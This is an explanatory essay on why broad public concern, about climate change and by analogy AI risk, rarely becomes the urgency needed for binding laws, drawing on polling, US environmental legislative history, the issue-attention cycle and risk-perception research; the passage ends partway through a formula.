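# Concern without urgency in climate and AI risk campaigns

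## What is the difference between concern and urgency?

Concern without urgency means that many people say a problem worries them, but few treat it as a priority or act on it. Climate change is a long-running example in the United States. Two thirds of American adults worry about it a great deal or a fair amount, but hardly anyone mentions it when pollsters ask for the country's most important problem, and binding climate law has come slowly. Polls on artificial intelligence (AI) now show a similar gap, so people who want legal limits on advanced AI have reason to ask what causes it and how much it matters.

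Concern here means the share of people who say they are worried about an issue when a survey asks about it directly. If 440 of 1,000 adults say climate change worries them a great deal, strong concern stands at 44%, and none of the 440 has had to weigh climate against anything else. Salience is how important an issue is to people relative to other issues. The same 1,000 adults might rank climate below rent, hospital bills and a war abroad, and then concern would be high and salience low. Both can be true because a person can worry about many issues and still consider some more important than others.

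Urgency is the belief that action is needed now, strong enough to change how people vote, give, organize or protest. A voter who would like a carbon tax but chooses candidates on schools and crime is concerned, while a voter who drops a congressman she otherwise likes because he backed a new coal plant feels urgency. Mobilization turns people who agree into people who act together through votes, lobbying, lawsuits, strikes or protest. Thirty neighbours who each dislike a planned refinery mobilize when they hire a lawyer and fill the council chamber. Campaigns usually aim for a binding commitment, which is a legal duty in a statute, treaty or court order that is specific enough for someone to break and has some means of enforcement, such as a law that caps a power plant's sulphur emissions and fines the owner for exceeding the cap.

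### How pollsters measure concern and salience

The simplest way to measure concern is to ask people how much they worry. Jones (2026), in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, reported that in a March 2026 Gallup poll, 44% of US adults worried "a great deal" about climate change, 22% a fair amount, 12% only a little and 23% not at all. The 44% is close to the record of 46%, set in 2020, in a series that goes back to 1989. In the same poll, 45% expected climate change to threaten their way of life. But the worry question doesn't make respondents choose between problems, so someone can say they worry a great deal about climate change, crime and the federal debt all at once.

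Lists of voting issues come a little closer to measuring salience because they tie the answer to a decision. The Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote in the 2026 congressional elections. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). For climate, researchers at George Mason University and Yale have tracked a comparable figure at each national election since 2014. In fall 2025, 35% of registered voters called global warming "very important" to their vote, including 65% of liberal Democrats and 4% of conservative Republicans, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*.

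Voters rate the issues on lists like Pew's one at a time, so they can call all of them very important. When they have to choose one, a voter who thinks both the economy and the climate very important has to give one up. In February 2026 Rasmussen Reports asked 1,061 likely voters which of eight issues would matter most to their vote (*Questions*, 2026). The economy got 48%, immigration 17%, health care 11% and climate change 2% (*Midterms 2026*, 2026). Climate's drop from 35% to 2% isn't a clean measure of the effect of forced choice, since the two surveys came from different organisations, some months apart, and one sampled registered voters while the other sampled likely voters. But those differences are unlikely to explain much of so large a drop.

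The best-known measure of salience is an open-ended question that Gallup has asked since the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers write down the answers and staff sort them into categories. People may give several answers, so the monthly totals in Gallup (2026) range from 133% to 140%. In July 2026, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 11% the cost of living. Gallup's combined category for the environment, pollution and climate change got 1% in five of the seven months from January to July and less than 0.5% in the other two.

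March was one of the two low months, and Gallup asked the worry question and the open question in the same March poll. If the sample was 1,200, as it was in July, then the 44% who worried a great deal about climate change were 528 people, and half of one percent was six people. For each person who brought up the environment unprompted, at least 88 worried a great deal about the climate, even though respondents could name a second or third problem. The margin of error, about four points, is too small to account for the gap.

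### Why the answers differ

Some of the gap comes from the wording. The open question is about this country today, whereas climate change is a worldwide problem and much of its damage lies ahead. For *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011), Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly assigned 906 members of a national panel to one of four versions of the question in September 2009. With the usual wording, 1% mentioned global warming or the environment first. When the question was about the most important problem facing the world today, 7% did, and for the world in the future, 14%. When it was about the most serious problem the world will face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it", 25% did, more than for any other problem. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% under the usual wording to 10% under this one. A telephone survey of 1,005 adults two months later had similar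 results, with 2% for the usual version and 21% for the last. In an online experiment, replacing only "important" with "serious" in the usual question left climate at 1%.

A score of 1% does not prove that Americans do not care. In the telephone survey, 76% also wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into serious future problems of this kind. But elections are about this country and the near future, so people who name a problem only when asked to think about the whole world, look ahead and suppose that nobody acts are showing something very like concern without urgency.

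The political scientist Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, had a more basic objection. He argued that "most important problem" mixes how much people care about an issue with how bad things are on that issue at the moment. Write $b_{ij}$ for the importance that person $i$ attaches to issue $j$, $S_{ij}$ for what that person wants, and $Q_j$ for what she is getting. The wider the distance between the last two, the more of a problem the issue is, and its weight as an important problem is the product

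$$IP_{ij} = b_{ij}\,|S_{ij} - Q_j|^{x}$$

where the exponent $x$ allows large gaps to count for more than their size. The most important problem is whichever issue has the highest $IP$. Wlezien gives a small grid of invented values, and two of them show the trouble. An issue with importance 0.9 and problem level 0.5 scores 0.45. An issue with importance 0.5 and problem level 1.0 scores 0.50. Call the first one climate and the second inflation: this person tells Gallup "inflation", though she cares about climate nearly twice as much.

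Mentions of climate can therefore fall even when neither the climate nor people's views of it have changed. Wlezien looked for this effect in yearly Gallup data from 1973 to 2000. When the economy weakened, mentions of economic problems rose, and mentions of foreign and other problems fell by almost the same total. He then used an index of leading economic indicators and a measure of how much Americans disliked Russia as rough gauges of how bad things were at home and abroad. Together they accounted for about 73% of the variance in economic mentions, just under 60% for foreign affairs and 68% for everything else. Changes in how much people care can explain at most the remaining variance. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because there are only 28 yearly observations and dislike of Russia is a crude measure of foreign threat. The displacement itself is easier to believe, and climate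 is among the other problems that people mention less in a recession.

The answers can change quickly. Mentions of immigration doubled from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February, after federal immigration agents killed two US citizens. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* (2026) treats the killings as a likely cause. By May, mentions had fallen to 8%. Americans' settled view of how much immigration matters probably did not change that much in four months.

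Rewording has not produced a clean measure of importance. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, compared "most important problem" with "most important issue" and got very similar answers. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, found that in 2005 British voters often cited whatever was prominent in the campaign, even when they were not especially knowledgeable, so some of them may have been describing the national agenda rather than their own priorities. The distinction matters for urgency. Miller, Krosnick and Fabrigar conclude that an issue's importance to oneself predicts behaviour much better than its importance to the country, which is what Gallup's question is about (summarised in adambrown.info's notes on *The origins of policy issue salience*).

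### What worried people do

Questions about what people have done or would give up provide more direct evidence of urgency, because urgency shows in behaviour. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason University, reports answers from 930 registered voters in April 2026. Of these, 58% would prefer a candidate who supports action on global warming, and 49% wanted the president and Congress to give the issue high or very high priority. Fewer, 25%, said they would vote only for a congressional candidate who supports using less fossil fuel, and for 59% a candidate's position on fossil fuels would not decide their vote. The 25% probably overstates urgency, because it includes 57% of liberal Democrats, many of whom can meet their condition by voting as they would have anyway.

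Even fewer people act. If asked, 31% would contact government officials about global warming, but only 10% had done so in the past year. Two percent were taking part in a campaign to persuade elected officials, and another 10% said they would definitely join one.

Americans who worry about global warming differ in how high they rank it among their worries. Researchers at George Mason and Yale sort Americans into six groups by their views on the issue. The Alarmed, 26% of the population, rank it first, and 92% of them are very worried about it, according to George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Top public worries in the U.S.* The Concerned, another 27%, worry most about the economy (56%), the cost of living (54%) and government corruption (53%). Concern without salience describes the Concerned well, but not the Alarmed. The Alarmed seem to have difficulty moving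 from worry to joining a campaign, since they make up about a quarter of the country but about one registered voter in fifty is in one.

### What makes a commitment binding

Three tests from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) help distinguish governments' climate promises from duties. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the people or states it covers, so that others can judge their conduct under the law's own rules and procedures. Precision means that the rule states unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. All three are matters of degree, and a text can be strong on one and weak on the others.

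Suppose a president announces that the country will halve its power-plant emissions by 2035. The pledge is fairly precise, but it has no legal force, and no court or agency has any power over it. If emissions haven't fallen by 2035, the failure will be embarrassing, but nobody can sue. Now suppose Congress writes the same number into a statute as a cap. A plant that exceeds its limit breaks the law, an agency writes and enforces the detailed rules, and courts interpret the law. Abbott and colleagues use this kind of cap as their model of hard law. They also note that a non-binding declaration can have the same content as a statute, so the content of a promise is a poor guide to whether it binds.

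International agreements often land somewhere in between. Abbott and colleagues rate several:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, from the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development | Low | High | Moderate |
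| Forest Principles (1992) | Low | High | Low |

The two ozone treaties show how a soft commitment can become a firm one. The Vienna Convention was formally binding, but it mostly urged countries to act in general terms. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added exact rules, and governments then set up a procedure for dealing with countries that failed to comply. The procedure is weaker than a court, but it seems to have had some effect on behaviour, so it counts as a modest means of enforcement. The protocol therefore qualifies as a binding commitment despite its low score on delegation.

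The UN climate convention, in force since 1994, is a more doubtful example of a binding commitment. This treaty requires governments to act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering "their specific national and regional development priorities, objectives, and circumstances". Abbott and colleagues call this a contingent obligation. A government can hardly break a duty that depends on its own priorities, so the convention is a weak commitment even though it is law.

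By design, the tests do not cover compliance or how strict the rule is. A cap set above current emissions would pass all three without requiring any cuts.

### The claim at issue

The claim is that broad concern without urgency does not produce binding commitments. The reasoning is that a government whose voters are worried but have other priorities will offer pledges, because pledges answer the worry and require little of it. It will accept rules that others can enforce against it only when enough people are ready to make refusal politically damaging.

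A test of the claim that binding laws require public urgency needs evidence of urgency from before the law and from another source, such as salience polls, votes decided by the issue, or the number of people who had organised. If the law itself counts as proof of urgency, no case can refute the claim. A strict law that passed when only 1% of people named the issue in Gallup's open question, and with little organising behind it, would be a counterexample. Years of mass protest that ended only in pledges would not be one, because the claim is that urgency is necessary, not that it is sufficient. But they would make the claim much less useful to campaigners.

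The claim also leaves unclear whose urgency is needed. One percent of American adults is more than two million people, and a national average cannot show whether they are scattered or organised.

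## Why did environmental law come quickly in the 1970s and climate law slowly afterwards?

Between the end of 1969 and the end of 1973, Congress passed most of the statutes that still govern America's air, water and wildlife, some almost unanimously. The same environmental movement took up climate change in the late 1980s, but nearly four decades later Congress has still not set a limit on carbon dioxide emissions. The constitution and many of the campaigning organisations were the same in both periods, so the difference must come from the problem or the politics around it.

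### The laws of 1969 to 1973

On 28 January 1969 an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California. It released three million gallons of oil and left a slick 35 miles long, according to National Geographic, and photographs of thousands of dead birds and marine mammals followed. On 22 June an oil slick on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire, burned for about half an hour and did some $50,000 of damage to railway bridges. No one photographed the fire, so *Time* magazine illustrated its article with a picture from 1952, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The river had burned more than ten times in the previous century, and Cleveland's voters had approved $100 million for sewers and treatment plants in 1968, according to the National Park Service's *The 1969 Cuyahoga River Fire*.

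By the following winter, the press was calling ecology the new student cause. A sceptical writer in *The Harvard Crimson* quoted a *New York Times* prediction that it would replace Vietnam. Organisers put attendance at the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, at 20 million, and economists have since used that day's rainfall to estimate the event's effects. When Gallup asked Americans to pick the three national problems that most needed the government's attention, 17% picked air and water pollution in 1965 and 53% did in 1970.

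The main statutes came within four years:

| Law | Became law | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act | January 1970 | Federal agencies must assess the environmental effects of major actions before taking them |
| Water Quality Improvement Act | April 1970 | Companies that spill oil are liable for it |
| Clean Air Act Amendments | December 1970 | National air standards, state plans to meet them, and a 90% cut in emissions from new cars |
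| Clean Water Act | October 1972 | No discharge from a pipe or similar source into rivers and lakes without a permit |
| Endangered Species Act | December 1973 | No killing or harming of listed animals, and no federal action that would jeopardise their survival |

The Senate passed its version of the clean air bill 73–0. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reports that the act required the best available controls at major new sources of pollution and greatly strengthened federal enforcement. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, 1975 model cars could emit at most 10% of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons allowed for 1970 models, and a limit on nitrogen oxides followed a year later. These limits were precise, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opened in December 1970, had the power to enforce them. Congress extended the carmakers' deadlines in 1977 but kept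 the standards.

### Climate agreements from 1988 to 2015

Climate change reached national politics in the hot, dry summer of 1988. On 23 June the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the warming trend was not natural variation, and a few colleagues publicly rebuked him for going beyond the evidence. The issue was not yet identified with either party. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed the UN framework convention on climate change, and the Senate approved it without recording individual votes.

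The UN climate convention required governments to count and report their emissions and to adopt climate policies of their own choosing. Developed countries also accepted a non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000. The United States therefore broke no rule when its emissions in 2000 were more than 10% above the 1990 level.

The Kyoto Protocol was supposed to make the aim binding. In July 1997, five months before governments finished it, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution advised the president not to sign any agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the US economy. Kyoto failed the first condition because it set no limits for developing countries.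 It required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012, with a separate limit for each (a 7% cut for the United States). President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and his successor rejected it in 2001. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. Canada, far above its limit, avoided this by giving notice in 2011 that it was leaving.

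Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. The conference only "took note" of the resulting accord and did not adopt it. The accord recognised a 2°C limit on warming and invited countries to list their own targets, but it was not legally binding.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the self-chosen targets and added a legal procedure. Each country must submit a target every five years, pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it, and report on progress. Countries are not obliged to meet their targets, and the compliance committee may not punish them. On the last day of the talks, the US delegation had "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence on developed countries' economy-wide cuts, because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent. President Obama then joined without a Senate vote, which also meant that a later president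 could leave without one. In the terms that Abbott and colleagues use, Kyoto had obligation and precision but lost the United States, while Paris attracted nearly every government by letting each decide the precise content of its own target.

### Climate law in late 2026

The main federal limits on US greenhouse gases came from the 1970 Clean Air Act. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. In 2009 the EPA found that they endanger public health, and this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limits on cars and power plants. The largest climate law Congress has passed, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, worked through subsidies. It passed with only Democratic votes, and a Republican Congress cut much of it back in 2025.

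The EPA rescinded the endangerment finding in February 2026, and a coalition of Democratic-led states, large cities and environmental groups sued in the D.C. federal appeals court. Menton, an opponent of climate rules, reported in August that most of the challengers had asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA would redo part of its analysis, and that briefing on the merits had not begun (*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026). A Supreme Court case may have slowed the next rollback (Chemnick, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, 2026). The EPA has nonetheless kept undoing Biden-era emissions rules, and Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes its latest move as legal groundwork for abandoning all climate regulation, if the courts allow it. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment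 Finding* estimates that repealing the car and power-plant standards will cause about $780 billion of harm from ordinary air pollution, in addition to the lost climate benefits.

The older kind of pollution law has held up better. In June 2026 the same appeals court refused the administration's request to revoke a Biden-era limit on soot (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). Soot is particulate matter, one of six common pollutants for which the Clean Air Act requires national standards (EPA, *Clean Air Act Requirements and History*), so an administration would find it much harder to argue that the agency lacked the authority to regulate it.

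The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and in the same month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention. The latest UN climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, ended on 22 November, two days late. Countries settled 36 agenda items, including the future of a fund for adapting to climate damage, but could not agree on the overarching Antalya Pact, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The dispute was over fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. Their publisher, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, and European delegates would presumably give a different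 account. Talks on the programme for cutting emissions and on what national targets should contain also failed, so both will be on the next conference's agenda.

Some binding climate law exists elsewhere. Britain has had statutory carbon budgets since 2008, and the European Union wrote its emissions targets into law in 2021. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate, although its opinion is not binding. No treaty in force today requires a major emitter to meet a fixed emissions target.

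### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs was watching the first of these periods when he published *Up and Down with Ecology* in 1972. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints the core of it. Downs thought that public interest in most domestic problems rises and falls in a regular pattern that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. He described five stages:

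1. A bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. Some dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes confident that the country can fix the problem fairly soon.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid a threatening subject and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering its second stage.
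5. The problem settles into a long twilight with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes set up during the second stage usually survive and go on having some effect.

Problems that follow this course tend not to harm most people directly, to come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to be too unexciting to hold an audience. Downs nonetheless expected the environment to hold public attention longer than most issues, as the conservative blog Power Line notes. He reasoned that pollution was visible and threatened nearly everyone, that the public could blame a small group of rich companies, and that technology could deal with much of it.

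The 1970s fit his account fairly well. Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act because of its cost, which is a third-stage objection, and in the later 1970s support for more environmental spending fell among both Democrats and Republicans in the General Social Survey. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote in 1995 that the excitement after the first Earth Day had lasted almost a decade and that she had watched the environment go through the whole cycle twice. The laws outlasted the excitement, and Congress kept adding to them after public interest had peaked, with statutes on drinking water (1974), toxic chemicals and hazardous waste (1976) and abandoned waste dumps (1980). The second stage can therefore be short if it leaves behind an agency, a set of committees and a habit of legislating.

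Climate change fits Downs's account less well. Attention surged in 1988, around 2006 and around 2019, and faded each time. Worry has not faded in the same way, since Gallup's 2026 reading is close to the record. Egan and Mullin (2017), in *Climate Change*, reviewed the polling and found no meaningful long-term change in overall opinion. Downs treated interest as a single quantity, but on climate, concern stays high while salience rises and falls.

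The third stage also came too early for climate law. In 1970 Congress voted for a 90% cut in car emissions before anyone knew how carmakers would achieve it or what it would cost. By the 1990s companies had dealt with the EPA for two decades and could estimate the cost of a climate bill while it was still in committee. The Clinton administration's 1993 proposal to tax energy by its heat content, the BTU tax, drew so many demands for exemptions that Congress replaced it with a small rise in the gasoline tax.

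### Focusing events

Downs's second stage usually needs a trigger. The political scientist John Kingdon called such triggers focusing events in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and argued that a disaster rarely changes policy by itself. Advocates need a problem that officials already recognise, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood, and they have only a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window, to combine these. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined a focusing event more tightly, as a sudden and fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or points to greater harm to come. The public and officials also learn of it at about the same time, so industry and government have little chance to settle on their own account first. Birkland found that these events matter more when organised groups are ready to use them. The *Exxon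 Valdez* tanker spill in 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade over oil-spill liability, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

The Santa Barbara oil spill also helped a law to pass. *Did a burning river really fuel landmark law's passage?* (Wittenberg, 2019) reports how congressional staffers from the period explained the origins of the water laws. Congress had tried and failed in 1968 to pass a bill on oil spills because members disagreed over whether and how to hold polluters accountable. After the spill, Lester Edelman, a lawyer for the House committee, went to California, and the Coast Guard sent him back with a test tube of oil for every member. The act that passed in 1970 made oil polluters liable.

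The Cuyahoga fire, by contrast, seems to have changed little in Washington. Tom Jorling, who was the Republican staff director of the Senate subcommittee on pollution, recalled that by June 1969 its members already knew the water law needed a complete overhaul and had put the job off for two years. In Edelman's account, the more cautious House acted because of an executive order of December 1970, in which Nixon created a pollution permit programme without asking Congress. Members resented the intrusion and started negotiating with the Senate. Both men were recalling events from half a century earlier, and staffers may well overrate what happened inside Congress, though neither had an obvious reason to play down a famous fire.

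The disasters climate change causes make poor focusing events for a limit on carbon dioxide. Hurricanes and droughts also happened before anyone burned coal, they are harder to trace to a particular company than an oil slick is, and the obvious response to a flood is a higher levee. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) note growing research that finds living through extreme weather raises support for climate policy, but the effect often fades quickly or depends on a person's party. The 1988 drought probably came closest to being a focusing event. It gave Hansen's testimony an audience, but Congress had no finished proposal for cutting carbon dioxide to pass while the public was paying attention.

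### Visibility and cost

The simplest explanation for the slowdown is that people could see and smell the pollution of 1970. Jorling remembered rivers so dirty that people would not go near them. Carbon dioxide has no smell, and its effects build up over decades. Robert Olson and Dave Rejeski, in an argument summarised by the Environmental Law Institute, point out that US political appointees stay about two years on average, so slow threats look to them like somebody else's problem. Carbon dioxide also spreads around the world. A city benefits directly from cleaning its river, but a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost for a small share of the benefit, and other countries can benefit without contributing. The Byrd-Hagel resolution was largely a complaint about this free riding.

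The invisibility of greenhouse gases cannot fully explain why climate law came slowly. The gases that destroy the ozone layer are also invisible and global, yet the US Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol to limit them in 1988. A few companies made those gases and expected to have substitutes, which suggests that cost matters more than visibility.

Lueck, Ramos Pastrana and Torrens (2024), in *The rise of environmental polarization in Congress*, argue that the early environmental laws had clear benefits and few identifiable losers, and that such opportunities then ran out. Some of those laws were still expensive. One required a 90% cut in car exhaust, and Nixon thought a water law was unaffordable. But carmakers could fit a catalytic converter, and people could keep burning gasoline and driving as before. Nobody had a comparable device for carbon dioxide, so cutting it meant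 burning less coal, oil and gas. Voters were unwilling to pay much for that. Gazmararian and colleagues cite an estimate that public opinion might tolerate a carbon price of as little as $2 to $8 per ton, which is less than a twentieth of the estimated $185 of damage from each ton.

Cost explains opposition to climate law in the 1990s better than it explains opposition today. Solar power, wind power and batteries have become far cheaper since Kyoto, yet opposition in Washington has hardened.

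### How the parties divided

In the Congress of 1969–70, Democrats were only slightly more likely than Republicans to vote the way environmental groups wanted, according to an analysis by the political scientist David Karol described in Quartz's *What it will take to get Republicans and Democrats to agree*. By 2016 the two parties were close to opposite extremes. The public followed, and between 2000 and 2017 the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 points to 49, according to Gallup polling reported by the Breakthrough Institute.

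Lueck and colleagues estimated how much a legislator's party alone affects their environmental votes. They compared districts that a Republican narrowly won with districts that a Democrat narrowly won, reasoning that such districts are otherwise alike. They measured votes with the annual score from the League of Conservation Voters, an advocacy group, which gives the percentage of key votes on which a member took the pro-environment side. Electing the Republican lowered the score by 39.1 points in the House and 49.7 in the Senate. A few hundred votes can therefore give nearly identical districts legislators with very different environmental records. The method cannot show why the parties came to differ, and accounts of the cause conflict.

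Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote a history of the partisan split for AI Impacts, a group that studies the effects of artificial intelligence, thinks the environmental movement could have avoided it. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, he argues that environmentalists allied themselves with Al Gore and the Democrats in the 1980s and 1990s without seeking a Republican counterpart, while fossil fuel companies found allies in conservative think tanks. The BTU tax and Kyoto then gave Republicans unpopular proposals to campaign against. He also blames the move from local causes, which often had support from both parties, to a single global one. His best evidence is that the split is recent and unusually wide in the United States. In 1990, more than 70% of both parties' supporters thought the country spent too little on the environment. In a 2021 Pew survey of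 17 advanced economies, the left-right gap in willingness to change one's life for the climate was nearly twice as wide in the United States as in any other country surveyed.

*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* objects that Heninger never shows that different choices by environmentalists would have changed the outcome. It argues instead that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies were each strong enough to capture a party, and that they collided in the 1990s because policies first threatened the companies' profits then. Lueck and colleagues similarly trace the split to costs that fell on rural areas and resource industries, which already leaned Republican. In their data, Democrats in Congress had higher scores than Republicans from 1970 onward, and the gap grew faster after 1990. This weakens Heninger's case more for Congress, which was already dividing, than for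 the public, where the gap had nearly closed by 1990. Egan and Mullin add that messages from political leaders and other elites widened the public divide, so the choices Heninger describes may still have mattered. The costs probably made some division likely, and the alliances of the 1990s made it deeper than it had to be.

Party division cannot explain the first decade of failure, however. In 1997 the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution 95–0, with senators of both parties opposing an emissions limit that would cost their own states money and not bind other countries. The BTU tax failed in a Congress that Democrats controlled, and so did the climate bill of 2009–10.

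The partisan division does explain why the climate measures that were adopted have been so easy to undo. Obama's EPA issued the endangerment finding and Trump's rescinded it. Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Trump left, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Senators of both parties voted for the Clean Air Act in 1970, and no president since has managed to get it repealed.

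## Why do people who accept a risk put off acting on it?

Many people who worry about climate change vote for the party that favours climate laws and do nothing more. Party division explains a good deal about Congress, but it doesn't explain this delay. Psychologists have offered several explanations for it since the 1970s. Some have held up better than others in tests, and a few that campaigners still rely on have done rather badly.

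### How people rate hazards

Engineers used to measure a hazard by the number of deaths expected from it, and were puzzled that the public feared nuclear power more than cars. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues tried to find out what the public judged hazards by instead, and Slovic summarised the results in *Perception of risk* (1987).

In their method, the psychometric paradigm, volunteers rate a long list of hazards on characteristics such as how voluntary, controllable and new the risk is, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it. The best-known version covered 81 hazards and 15 characteristics, which gave 1,215 average ratings.

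Many of those numbers carry the same information, because hazards that people call uncontrollable also tend to get high ratings for being fatal, catastrophic and dreadful. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that uses this overlap to replace many ratings with a few. Write $x_{hk}$ for the average rating of hazard $h$ on characteristic $k$, measured from the average over all hazards. Then

$$x_{hk} \approx a_k D_h + c_k U_h$$

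where $D_h$ and $U_h$ are two scores for the hazard, and $a_k$ and $c_k$ say how closely the characteristic follows each score. Slovic called the first score "dread risk" and the second "unknown risk", which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Each hazard then becomes a point on a map. Nuclear fallout, reactor accidents and nerve gas lie at the high end of dread. Chemical hazards, radiation and DNA technology are high on the unknown scale, while bicycles are low on both. Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

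Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that people who picture climate change as a slow shift in temperature and storms will see something familiar that they could escape, say by moving from Miami to Vancouver. Only rapid, catastrophic change, or worldwide hardship for future generations, seemed likely to cause dread. She did not support this argument with ratings of climate change.

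The map is also a simplification. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk on nine characteristics. Two components accounted for almost 80% of the variation, but most of that came from the first, which correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought a hazard was. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and did not match "unknown" cleanly. Dread is therefore the more reliable part of Slovic's result.

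### Where people place AI

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto et al., 2025) reports an April 2025 survey in which 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rated seven digital hazards. Only generative AI scored high on both dread and the unknown. Malware, phishing and identity theft also scored high on dread, but the workers found them familiar. Yet the workers rated generative AI and internet browsing lowest for overall risk.

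Slovic's findings would predict a higher rating. The definition may partly explain the difference, because it described software that produces text, images and videos, gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, and did not mention loss of control or extinction. The ratings therefore show how people see a product that some of them use at work, and are little evidence of their views on existential risk from AI.

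Usefulness may also have lowered the rating. People often think useful technologies are safer, as *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes for fields from gene technology to nuclear power. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that perceived benefits counted for more than perceived risks in people's overall judgement of AI. Familiarity has a similar effect. Nuclear engineers see less risk in nuclear power than the public does, and academic AI experts see less in AI. Climate scientists, unusually, are more alarmed than the public. Weber attributes this to their trust in statistics and to what some of them have seen in the Arctic and the Pacific.

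Carbone and colleagues also sorted the workers into four groups by their ratings. The Concerned Bystanders had medium to high dread and uncertainty, and reported the fewest precautions online. That looks like concern without urgency on a small scale. But the groups overlap heavily, with a separation of 0.10 on a measure where 1 means completely distinct groups, so the label is best read as describing a tendency.

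### Experience and description

Weber argues that people protect themselves mainly because they feel alarmed, and rarely because they have calculated that they should. They can come to feel at risk by living through harm or by reading about it, and she thinks experience is much more effective. She thinks this partly explains why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent who reads that one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis focuses on the seizure, while a doctor who has vaccinated thousands of children without seeing a seizure relies on that experience.

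Weber, Shafir and Blais tested the difference with card decks. One group drew cards from two decks until they knew which they preferred, then drew one card for real money. Another group saw pie charts of what the decks contained. In every pair, one deck paid a sure amount and the other was a gamble with the same average payoff.

| Sure amount | Gamble | Chose the sure amount after drawing cards | Chose the sure amount after seeing the odds |
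|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 68% | 40% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 39% | 25% |
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 58% | 24% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 42% | 45% |

With the $9 deck, most people who saw the odds paid to avoid a one-in-ten chance of getting nothing, while most people who had drawn cards took the chance. With the 10% chance of $10, the people who had drawn cards again behaved as if the rare outcome hardly mattered. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because one of the even gambles also produced a 34-point gap.

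Weber's explanation is that people who learn from experience keep updating an impression and give recent events the most weight. A standard formula for this is

$$V_t = V_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - V_{t-1})$$

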